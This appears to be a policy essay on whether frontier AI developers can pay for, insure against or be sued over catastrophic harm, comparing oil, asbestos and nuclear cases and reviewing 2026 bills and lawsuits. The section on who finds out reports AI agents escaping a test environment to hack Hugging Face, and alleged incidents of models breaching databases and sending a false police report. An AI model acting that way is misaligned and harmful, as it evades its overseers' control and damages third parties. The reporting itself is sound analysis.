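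The commission also recommended that the oil industry create a body like INPO, independent of its lobby. But the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobby group, set one up in 2011. Oil companies don't have to pay for each other's spills as reactor owners do for each other's accidents, so they have less reason to make such a body strict.

### Asbestos: harm that arrives decades later

Builders and shipyards used asbestos for insulation and fireproofing, and workers breathed in the dust. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. For decades the makers of asbestos products faced little risk from lawsuits. Workers' compensation laws stopped most people from suing their employers, and many of those who became ill didn't know why.

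Asbestos makers knew more than victims and regulators did and, as with DuPont's chemical, controlled much of the evidence those groups needed. In 1935 the president of one company wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest US producer, that the less anyone said about asbestos, the better off their companies were.

In 1973 a federal appeals court ruled in *Borel v. Fibreboard* that asbestos manufacturers were liable to an insulation worker they had not warned of the danger. Hundreds of thousands of claims followed. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, while it still had more assets than debts, because it expected more claims than it could pay. About 100 companies with asbestos liabilities have now gone bankrupt.

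The bankruptcies created an unusual form of compensation, in which a court moves a company's asbestos liabilities into a trust and victims claim from the trust instead of suing. The company funds the trust with cash, insurance money or shares. Congress wrote this arrangement into bankruptcy law in 1994. The trusts have to save money for people who are not ill yet, so most pay only part of each claim. The Johns-Manville trust opened in 1988 and paid claims in full, but it soon ran short. It cut payments to 10% of a claim's value in 1995 and to 5% in 2001, which meant $10,000 on a $200,000 claim.

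The companies that used asbestos were often rich when they exposed workers, so asset requirements at the time would not have excluded them. Compulsory insurance might have helped victims more, if the policies in force in the year of exposure had paid regardless of when the illness appeared. Many old policies worked this way, and they became a major source of the trusts' money.

Regulation came late too. British inspectors documented the lung disease asbestosis among factory workers in 1930, and rules on factory dust followed in 1931, but the rules did not protect people who installed asbestos insulation. The United States had no national workplace limit until 1971. It tightened the limit repeatedly, and by 1994 the limit was a hundredth or less of the original. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban in 1991 because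 the agency had not shown that milder rules would be inadequate. In 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still used in the country.

### What caused the improvements?

US asbestos consumption peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 and fell by more than half by 1980. The *Borel* ruling came in 1973, but the government had just tightened the workplace limit, and in the same year it banned most spraying of asbestos insulation. Customers were also learning about the danger. Any of these could explain much of the fall, and the national figures don't show how much each contributed.

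US reactors raise the same problem. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident, US commercial reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years and had two partial meltdowns, that one and one at the small Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966. At that rate, the more than 4,500 reactor-years since would have produced about 18 more, but there have been none. Even if the true earlier rate was one in 2,000 reactor-years, the chance of no meltdowns since without any improvement is only about 10%. Reactors almost certainly became safer. But new NRC rules, INPO's inspections, higher insurance requirements and better training all came within a few years of one another, so it isn't possible to tell from the record how much each contributed. The liability cap was in force before and after the accident, so it can't explain the change.

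All three industries are famous because something went badly wrong. A liability rule that prevented a disaster would leave no case to study, so histories like these tend to make both liability and regulation look worse than they are. They also make it easy to find an ignored warning, such as TEPCO's tsunami calculation, without counting similar warnings that were not followed by a disaster.

The cases are more useful for testing claims that something always holds. TEPCO's failure to act on that calculation shows that unlimited liability does not guarantee care, even at a large company that was sure to face claims. BP's $65 billion bill shows that a legal limit may have little effect on what a rich company pays.

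## Whether AI developers could pay, be insured or be sued

BP could pay for the Macondo spill partly because it had oilfields to sell. The companies that build the most capable AI systems are valued far higher than BP, but some own little that a court could sell, and the two best known are losing money.

### What the developers own

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed figures because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. At the offer price of $83 a share it was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it has yet to issue, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). On 30 September it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. The sale should bring in another $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI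 safety after record IPO*, and companies including Nvidia and Alphabet bought $26 billion of shares privately. The total is about $237 billion, less whatever Anthropic has spent since September.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private. Its valuation comes from a funding round described in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), and its financial results come from press accounts of an investor presentation, summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

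| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Value in November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |

US rules require a company to have its annual accounts audited before it sells shares to the public. But Anthropic's third-quarter results are unaudited, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), and OpenAI doesn't have to publish accounts.

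At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI loses about $44 billion a year. The $122 billion it raised in March and the $20 billion it hopes to raise in the current round would cover a little over three years of losses at that rate. The amount OpenAI could pay after an accident therefore depends heavily on when the accident happens.

Other developers have more secure businesses behind them. SpaceX, which owns the maker of the Grok models, was worth about $1.77 trillion when it went public in June, and its rockets and satellites would go on earning money after an AI disaster. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. But US law usually protects a parent company from its subsidiary's debts, as in the *Bestfoods* pollution case, so victims can collect from a rich parent only if the courts let them. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair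 Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four nonprofits against five developers, names SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC as defendants, but not SpaceX.

### What would be left after a disaster

Market value is what investors will pay for a share of future profits, and it can fall quickly. In October some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some financial details, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). A catastrophe would be much worse news. To pay a judgment out of its market value, Anthropic would have to sell new shares, and buyers would pay only for the profits they still expected.

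Apart from cash and short-term investments, Anthropic has little it could sell. These made up $131.7 billion of its $147.4 billion in total assets on 30 June, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Most of the company's value lies in its models and staff, but staff can leave, and after a catastrophe one of the models might be what caused it.

Victims would also have to share the cash with other creditors. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with about $70 billion due within a year. Suppose it went bankrupt with $237 billion left, while victims claimed $1 trillion and suppliers claimed $300 billion for broken contracts. If the court divided the money in proportion to the claims, the victims would get $182 billion, or 18 cents on the dollar. Lenders with a claim on particular assets would collect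 first, leaving the victims even less.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, uses two past disasters as reference points for h, the size of the harm. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. Friedman argues that an AI system could help someone cripple infrastructure on a larger scale than Katrina did or release a virus worse than COVID-19. The table compares both figures, and the $1 trillion catastrophe in Weil's drug-trial example, with Anthropic's resources before any other creditor takes a share.

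| Harm | Share payable from $237 billion in cash | Share payable if the full $1.5 trillion became cash |
|---|---|---|
| $125 billion (Katrina) | All | All |
| $1 trillion (Weil's example) | 24% | All |
| $16 trillion (COVID-19 in the US) | 1.5% | 9% |

Unlike Boyce Hydro, Anthropic could now pay for a disaster the size of Hurricane Katrina, but it could pay only a small fraction of the cost of a pandemic.

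The right-hand column overstates what victims could collect, but it may be the better guide to how much reason the company has to be careful. Founders and employees who own shares would lose most of their wealth if a disaster destroyed the business, whether or not anyone won a lawsuit. Under the formula from Shavell's example, h/(q·y), if a suit is certain and the harm is $16 trillion, a company with $237 billion to lose has accidents about 67 times as often as it should, and one with $1.5 trillion to lose has them about 11 times as often. Even with $1.5 trillion at stake, the owners lose no more from a $16 trillion disaster than from a $2 trillion one.

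### Can they insure?

Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. It also said it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares this with the early years of cyber insurance, when ordinary policies covered computer attacks without mentioning them. Insurers then added exclusions, and a separate market for cyber insurance developed.

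Insurers are now excluding AI risks from some policies and selling others specifically for AI. In 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some of their policies. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is about a quarter of one per cent of the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

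In his December 2025 article, Trout argues that insurance could still make AI developers more careful if the government designed the market. He sees several reasons why they take too little care now, apart from their inability to pay for the largest harms:

- They are racing for market share.
- Safety research has high upfront costs, and rivals can use the results.
- One company's disaster would damage the reputation of the whole industry.
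- Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

Trout would require a few leading developers to buy cover for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. They would buy it from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that they own together. He rejects a broader requirement to insure against all AI harms, which he thinks would produce many shallow policies. The law would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure. A captive's premiums stay within the same corporate group, so nobody outside it has a reason to check on safety. Trout also thinks insurance works best if the law makes one party liable without proof of fault, as it does for nuclear operators.

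A monopoly could improve an insurance market because a single insurer would have no rivals to undercut, whereas competing insurers may cut prices and go easy on inspections to win customers. The single insurer would also keep the benefit of any safety research it paid for, because fewer accidents would mean fewer claims.

Trout's employer insures AI risks, so it stands to gain if governments see insurance as a way to control AI. He writes that the company did not fund the article, which had support from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. His preferred design might also not suit a start-up insurer, because the developers would own the only company selling the compulsory cover.

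Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a more pessimistic lesson from cyber insurance in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham had already argued that insurers often fail to agree on common safety standards and may encourage customers to complete checklists instead of reducing risk. In earlier research, Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found that after a data breach, lawyers often tell investigators not to write down what went wrong, because victims could use the report in court. If the same happened with AI insurance, other developers would not learn from an accident.

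Trout's design deals with price-cutting but not the secrecy problem, since a mutual insurer would also save money when victims lost their cases. The mutual would start with no claims to study, so it would have to rely on inspections and tests.

A policy limit also gives the insurer too little reason to insist on precautions. Suppose the insurer covers up to $50 billion, and a precaution would cut the chance of a $16 trillion disaster by 1 in 10,000. The precaution would reduce society's expected loss by $1.6 billion but the insurer's by only $5 million. A developer with $237 billion already has more at stake than its insurer would. For a company that rich, the main benefit of compulsory insurance would be an outside inspector with the power to refuse cover, and a government could get the same benefit by requiring a licence. Insurance would do more to change the behaviour of a small developer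 with a dangerous model and $1 billion in the bank.

### Making rivals pay for one another

Friedman proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all of it, the other leading developers should have to pay the rest. He borrows the idea from state funds that make insurance companies cover the claims of an insurer that fails. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, which a formula would estimate from things like computing power, model size and AI revenue.

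Suppose five developers can each pay $100 billion, and each has a 1% chance a year of causing $300 billion of harm. Without the scheme, victims of an accident collect $100 billion, and each developer expects to lose $1 billion a year from its own accidents. With the scheme, victims collect the full $300 billion, because the other four developers each pay $50 billion of the remaining $200 billion. Each developer then expects to lose another $2 billion a year from its rivals' accidents, twice as much as from its own.

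Suppose one developer could halve its risk by spending $900 million. That would reduce expected harm by $1.5 billion a year, but it would save the developer only $500 million, so the developer wouldn't do it alone. Each of its four rivals would save $250 million. No single rival would pay the remaining $400 million, but all four would gain if they contributed $100 million each.

The scheme therefore gives the industry as a whole the right incentive, as long as the developers can act together. Friedman expects them to sign safety agreements, arrange outside audits and set up mutual insurers like those that large law firms share. He suggests an exemption from antitrust law, because competition authorities might otherwise object.

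The race he wants to slow is also the main reason to doubt that rivals would cooperate. A developer would have to open its work to inspectors who answer to its competitors, and those competitors would gain if an inspection delayed its next product. US nuclear operators accepted inspection by an industry body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but electricity companies then mostly served separate areas and did not compete for customers.

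AI developers already have a strong reason to worry about one another's accidents. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists the risk that a serious incident at any leading developer could turn the public against the industry and bring in sweeping regulation. If such an incident cut the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 10%, its shareholders would lose $150 billion, three times the $50 billion payment in the example. Yet by Friedman's own account, developers are still racing and underinvesting in safety. A smaller financial threat might not change that. But a payment set by law is easier to foresee than a fall in the share price, and it would give the victims some money.

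The scheme could use the leverage that some rivals have over one another. Anthropic has agreed to buy about $121 billion of computing from Google and up to $120.5 billion from SpaceX's AI unit, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Google also owns more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares. Either supplier could make safety a condition of its next contract, but both profit when Anthropic grows, so they may not want to slow it down.

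Friedman's formula measures a developer's activity level more than its care. A developer that spent an extra $900 million on safety would owe the same share as before, while one that sold less would owe a smaller share. The formula would discourage growth more than carelessness unless it also counted something like the results of independent safety tests.

Friedman also considers what happens if a developer expects its rivals to bail it out. His simplest answer is that the rivals pay nothing until the developer has spent everything it has. But he would consider exceptions, for example for a developer close to a safety breakthrough. Every developer in trouble would then have a reason to claim it was close to one, and officials would have to judge the claim during a disaster. His other suggestion, that the rivals' money should be a loan the developer has to repay, avoids this problem.

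Even under this scheme, five developers with $100 billion each could pay only about 3% of a $16 trillion loss, and paying it would bankrupt all five. The scheme also takes effect only after a court finds some developer liable, so, as Friedman accepts, developers that rarely lose in court would have little reason to watch their rivals.

### Who finds out

In July 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

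A victim may notice a break-in quickly, but the developer has the records that can show whose agent did it. OpenAI took a week to connect the break-in to its agent and then made the connection public. A less open company, or one that never checked, might have left the victim with nobody to sue, a weakness of liability that also benefited DuPont.

Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits behind the November lawsuit allege that the break-in was one of many, and that developers went on to investigate dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of cases in which AI models acted without human control. Their examples include unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico. They also say a model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and another got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. News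 reports cited by the plaintiffs name OpenAI in the first two cases and Anthropic in the other two. No court has tested these claims.

Incidents like these may never lead to a claim for damages, because each victim can lose less than a lawsuit costs. The punitive damages Weil proposes could make such claims worth bringing, but only if courts had already accepted the idea or a legislature had written it into law.

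Even a victim with a large loss would face difficult legal questions. A federal law against hacking lets victims sue, but only for intentional break-ins, and a developer can argue that no person intended its AI agent to break in. The victim might then have to prove negligence.

### Who has sued

The nonprofits that sued on 12 November did not ask for damages, so Hugging Face and the Australian government would receive nothing if the suit succeeded. The nonprofits want a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies from developing more advanced models, and they say the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. California's unfair competition law normally requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property themselves, which may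 be hard for campaign groups.

Much of the plaintiffs' case relies on statements by the companies' leaders. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that they cite comments such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25% chance of a disastrous outcome. Executives who expect their warnings to be cited in lawsuits have a reason to stop giving them. Companies that sell shares to the public have less choice, because US law requires them to tell investors about serious risks. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its prospectus to these risks.

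State governments have more power to sue, since they can seek penalties without having suffered a loss. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it misrepresented the safety of ChatGPT and harmed children. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models follow human values.

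By granting these requests for court orders, judges would be regulating AI research before harm occurs. They would have to decide which research is too dangerous, without technical staff to help.

### What courts have decided

Two May 2025 rulings on injuries from chatbots favored opposite sides. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI before trial, partly because the company warned users that ChatGPT's answers could be wrong and because the host had suffered no measurable loss. The journalist had not believed the answer or published it.

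In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that free-speech law protected what the chatbot wrote. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the death.

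Authors had more success suing over copyright. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, they sued Anthropic for downloading pirated copies of their books, and the company settled for $1.5 billion, nearly a fifth of its operating loss for 2025. The case avoided most of the obstacles that make a developer hard to sue. The authors could list the books, nobody doubted who had copied them, and copyright law sets a minimum payment for each work, so the authors didn't have to prove their losses. The judge had also let them sue as a group.

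The victims of an epidemic that someone started with an AI system's help would have none of these advantages. They would have to identify the person and the system he used, and then persuade a court that he couldn't have done it without the system. The developer could answer that the person would have found the same information in a library.

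## What lawmakers have chosen for AI so far

Legislators have proposed making such claims easier to win, ruling them out, and requiring AI developers to take precautions before anyone falls ill. Most of what had become law by December 2026 imposes duties that the largest developers must meet before any harm occurs. Bills to widen or remove liability have mostly stalled.

| Instrument | Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 |
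|---|---|---|
| Advance duties | EU AI Act | In force, in stages |
| Advance duties | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| Advance duties | New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Advance duties | Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Advance duties | FRONTIER Act (US House) | Not passed; a sponsor is rewriting it |
| Advance duties | Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | Private draft |
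| Advance duties | White House Accord | Six companies signed; voluntary |
| Liability | EU Product Liability Directive | National laws due by 9 December 2026 |
| Liability | EU AI Liability Directive | Commission withdrew it in 2025 |
| Liability | AI LEAD Act, AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act (US Congress) | Not passed |
| Liability | Future of Life Institute's model bill | Template for legislators |
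| Shield from liability | Illinois's SB 3444 | Stalled since May 2026 |
| Shield from liability | RISE Act (US Senate) | Not passed |
| Duties and liability | California's SB 1047 | Governor vetoed it in 2024 |

The federal bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Europe: both instruments, with gaps

The European Union has come closest to using regulation and liability together. Its AI Act puts heavy duties on developers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", and it presumes such a risk in any model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train. These developers must test their models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. If a developer falls short, the European Commission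 can fine it before anyone is hurt, while it still has the money to pay. The fine can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate of revenue.

The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a manufacturer refuses to hand over court-ordered evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The old directive let countries cap a producer's total liability for identical defects, at no less than €70 million, and the new one removes that option.

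Under the directive, courts also presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule, but obeying the rules does not generally excuse the manufacturer. This is close to the mix of lenient rules and strict courts that De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci defend. But the directive leaves out many of the losses a catastrophe would cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, lost data or damage to property they don't use solely for work. A bank hacked by an AI agent could not claim under it, nor could workers who lost only their wages. In most countries a manufacturer also escapes liability if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, and this defence may cover many failures of advanced AI.

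The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped some of these claimants in lawsuits based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose records about high-risk AI systems and presumed that a company's breach of duty caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business harmed by an AI system in Europe therefore has to rely on ordinary national fault rules.

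### California and New York settle for safety plans

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, a bill that combined safety duties with liability. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The attorney general could have sued after such harm, or before it if a violation created an imminent threat. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it selected models by their size and cost when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous.

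In September 2025, Newsom signed a milder successor, the California Legislature's *SB 53*. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but it drops the general duty of reasonable care and the audits. Developers count as large if they have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, give the state their internal risk assessments confidentially and protect whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

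The RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended act closely follows California's law.

Both states let developers write their own safety plans, which avoids the objection that officials know too little to write them. However, a developer that could not pay for a catastrophe has little reason to write a strict plan. In Shavell's terms, the company chooses its own standard, s, and will tend to choose the level of care it would have taken anyway. Any extra care under the laws then depends on publicity, incident reports and whistleblowers. The plans may still help victims, because a jury can compare what a developer did with what it promised.

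### The Illinois contest

Illinois lawmakers considered a very different bargain in the spring of 2026, and two of the largest developers took opposite sides. Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 on 4 February, and OpenAI supported it. Until then, OpenAI had mostly opposed restrictive bills, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that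 acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

These conditions were light. The protocol had to give only a high-level summary of the developer's tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and security, and could black out trade secrets. The developer had to follow the protocol before releasing the model, but its protection did not depend on what it did afterwards. Nobody outside the company had to check either document. A developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

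A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's requirements for general-purpose models, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Another clause treated compliance with a substantially similar law in another state as compliance with the Illinois one. The largest developers already have to obey California's SB 53, so they would have received immunity without doing anything more if Illinois courts had found the two laws similar enough.

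OpenAI told reporters that it wanted a consistent framework across the states, with penalties like those in California and New York. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. That is an overstatement, since developers could still be sued for recklessness or for smaller harms. Anthropic instead testified for SB 3261, which would have required independent audits of developers' safety and child-protection plans.

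Cunningham's bill did not get out of committee. It missed its last deadline on 22 May, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The Senate had already passed a different bill, SB 315, by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May. That bill had been idle from April 2025 until Senator Mary Edly-Allen began amending it in May 2026. The House passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May, and Cunningham then became a co-sponsor, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, according to the Daily Herald.

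SB 315 follows the California and New York laws and adds an annual audit by an independent third party, a first in the United States. The audit applies to developers with more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements for its safety framework. Such an audit should catch a developer that skips a test it promised to run, but it is less likely to catch one that never promised the test.

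Under SB 315, the attorney general can seek up to $3 million for each violation. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about 23 minutes, so the law depends on developers caring about their reputations or about how a jury would view a failed audit. The law also creates no right for private citizens to sue. According to the Daily Herald, legislators added that clause late, along with changes to the audit rules that addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others. New York's act has the same clause, and California's leaves penalties to the attorney general. Victims in all three states can still bring ordinary tort claims.

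### Trading immunity for disclosure

Giving developers immunity in exchange for disclosure might bring more dangers to light if, as Ramakrishnan argues, fear of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for them. But SB 3444 would have made it riskier for a developer to know about a danger, because it removed liability for carelessness and kept it for recklessness, which generally means ignoring a known danger.

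The earlier example of a $1 million test that might find a serious flaw shows the problem. Suppose the accident would do $2 billion of harm instead of $500 million. Testing and repair would still cost $5 million on average, but they would now prevent $30 million of expected harm.

Under ordinary negligence law, a developer that skipped the test would expect to pay $12 million, even if victims had only a 30% chance of proving that it should have found the flaw, so it would run the test. Under SB 3444, it would expect to pay nothing if it skipped the test. If it ran the test, found the flaw and released the model anyway, a court could find it reckless and make it pay for all the harm. The bill required the developer to describe its testing procedures but let it choose them, so the cheapest course would have been to leave this test out.

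The shield covered disasters starting at $1 billion, and Anthropic has about $237 billion. For disasters between those amounts, the company could pay, and the threat of a judgment could make it more careful. The shield is easier to defend for a $16 trillion pandemic, where liability does little good because no company could pay.

US nuclear operators must be licensed, buy insurance and share the cost of one another's accidents, and in return their liability is capped. SB 3444 would have removed AI developers' liability, except for harm they caused intentionally or recklessly, if they produced two documents.

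The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, offers a similar trade in a narrower field. It would protect AI developers from liability when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish a description of the model and its instructions and update it as new failures appear. They would lose the protection if they were reckless. A patient could still sue the doctor, who probably has malpractice insurance and can decide not to trust the tool. Victims of an AI-assisted biological attack could sue only the attacker, who couldn't pay them.

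Lawmakers could also bar the use of AI incident reports as evidence in damages suits, instead of shielding developers from liability. After a plane crash, plaintiffs in US damages suits can't use the federal accident board's report as evidence, but they can still sue the airline. A similar rule for AI would give developers less reason to hide a danger without reducing their reason to prevent it.

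### Washington: many bills and no statute

Some federal bills would make it easier to sue. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, after parents of children harmed by chatbots testified to Congress. It would treat AI systems as products and let individuals and attorneys general sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breach of warranty or strict liability, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. A plaintiff claiming defective design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design was feasible, which is hard for advanced models. However, the plaintiff could use the accident itself as evidence of a defect if such accidents ordinarily result from one.

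Under the AI LEAD Act, a business that deploys an AI system could also ask to be dropped from a lawsuit if the developer is available and solvent. If the developer is bankrupt, the business may have to stay in the case, which gives it some reason to avoid developers that couldn't pay damages. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 goes further in easing what plaintiffs must prove. They would not have to show a better design if the actual one was "manifestly unreasonable", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

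The break-in at Hugging Face prompted bills aimed at AI agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would extend the federal hacking law, which now covers only intentional break-ins, to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. It would also make developers liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

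Because the bill uses the phrase "had reason to know," a developer could not escape responsibility simply by failing to test. The bill also includes criminal penalties, which can deter executives whose company could never pay for the damage.

On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers when their AI agents cause harm (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework that would require developers to report incidents such as losing control of an agent. These reports would help victims learn whom to sue.

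Other proposals would let the government stop a model before it does harm. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the summer of 2026, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order to restrict or suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

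Senate negotiators were working in September on a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary would be able to ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). A developer could then have to answer the negligence question, whether it took reasonable care, before an accident instead of after it, and the government would need officials who could judge the answer.

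Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, while the White House stayed Republican. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

### Anthropic's draft and the White House Accord

Anthropic, which had argued for audits in Illinois, also wrote a federal bill. The draft AEGIS Act would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, according to CNA's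 *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

No other part of the government could suspend a model under the draft. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and the draft seems to rule out a repeat without a judge's order. Court review protects a company from arbitrary decisions but takes time, and the judge would have to quickly weigh technical evidence about a danger that the evaluator considers imminent.

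The draft would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but preserve victims' ordinary claims under state liability law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the override as a trade for a stronger national standard. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the draft was not a very strong standard. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft differs from SB 3444 in keeping ordinary liability, so a developer that passed its evaluation could still lose in court.

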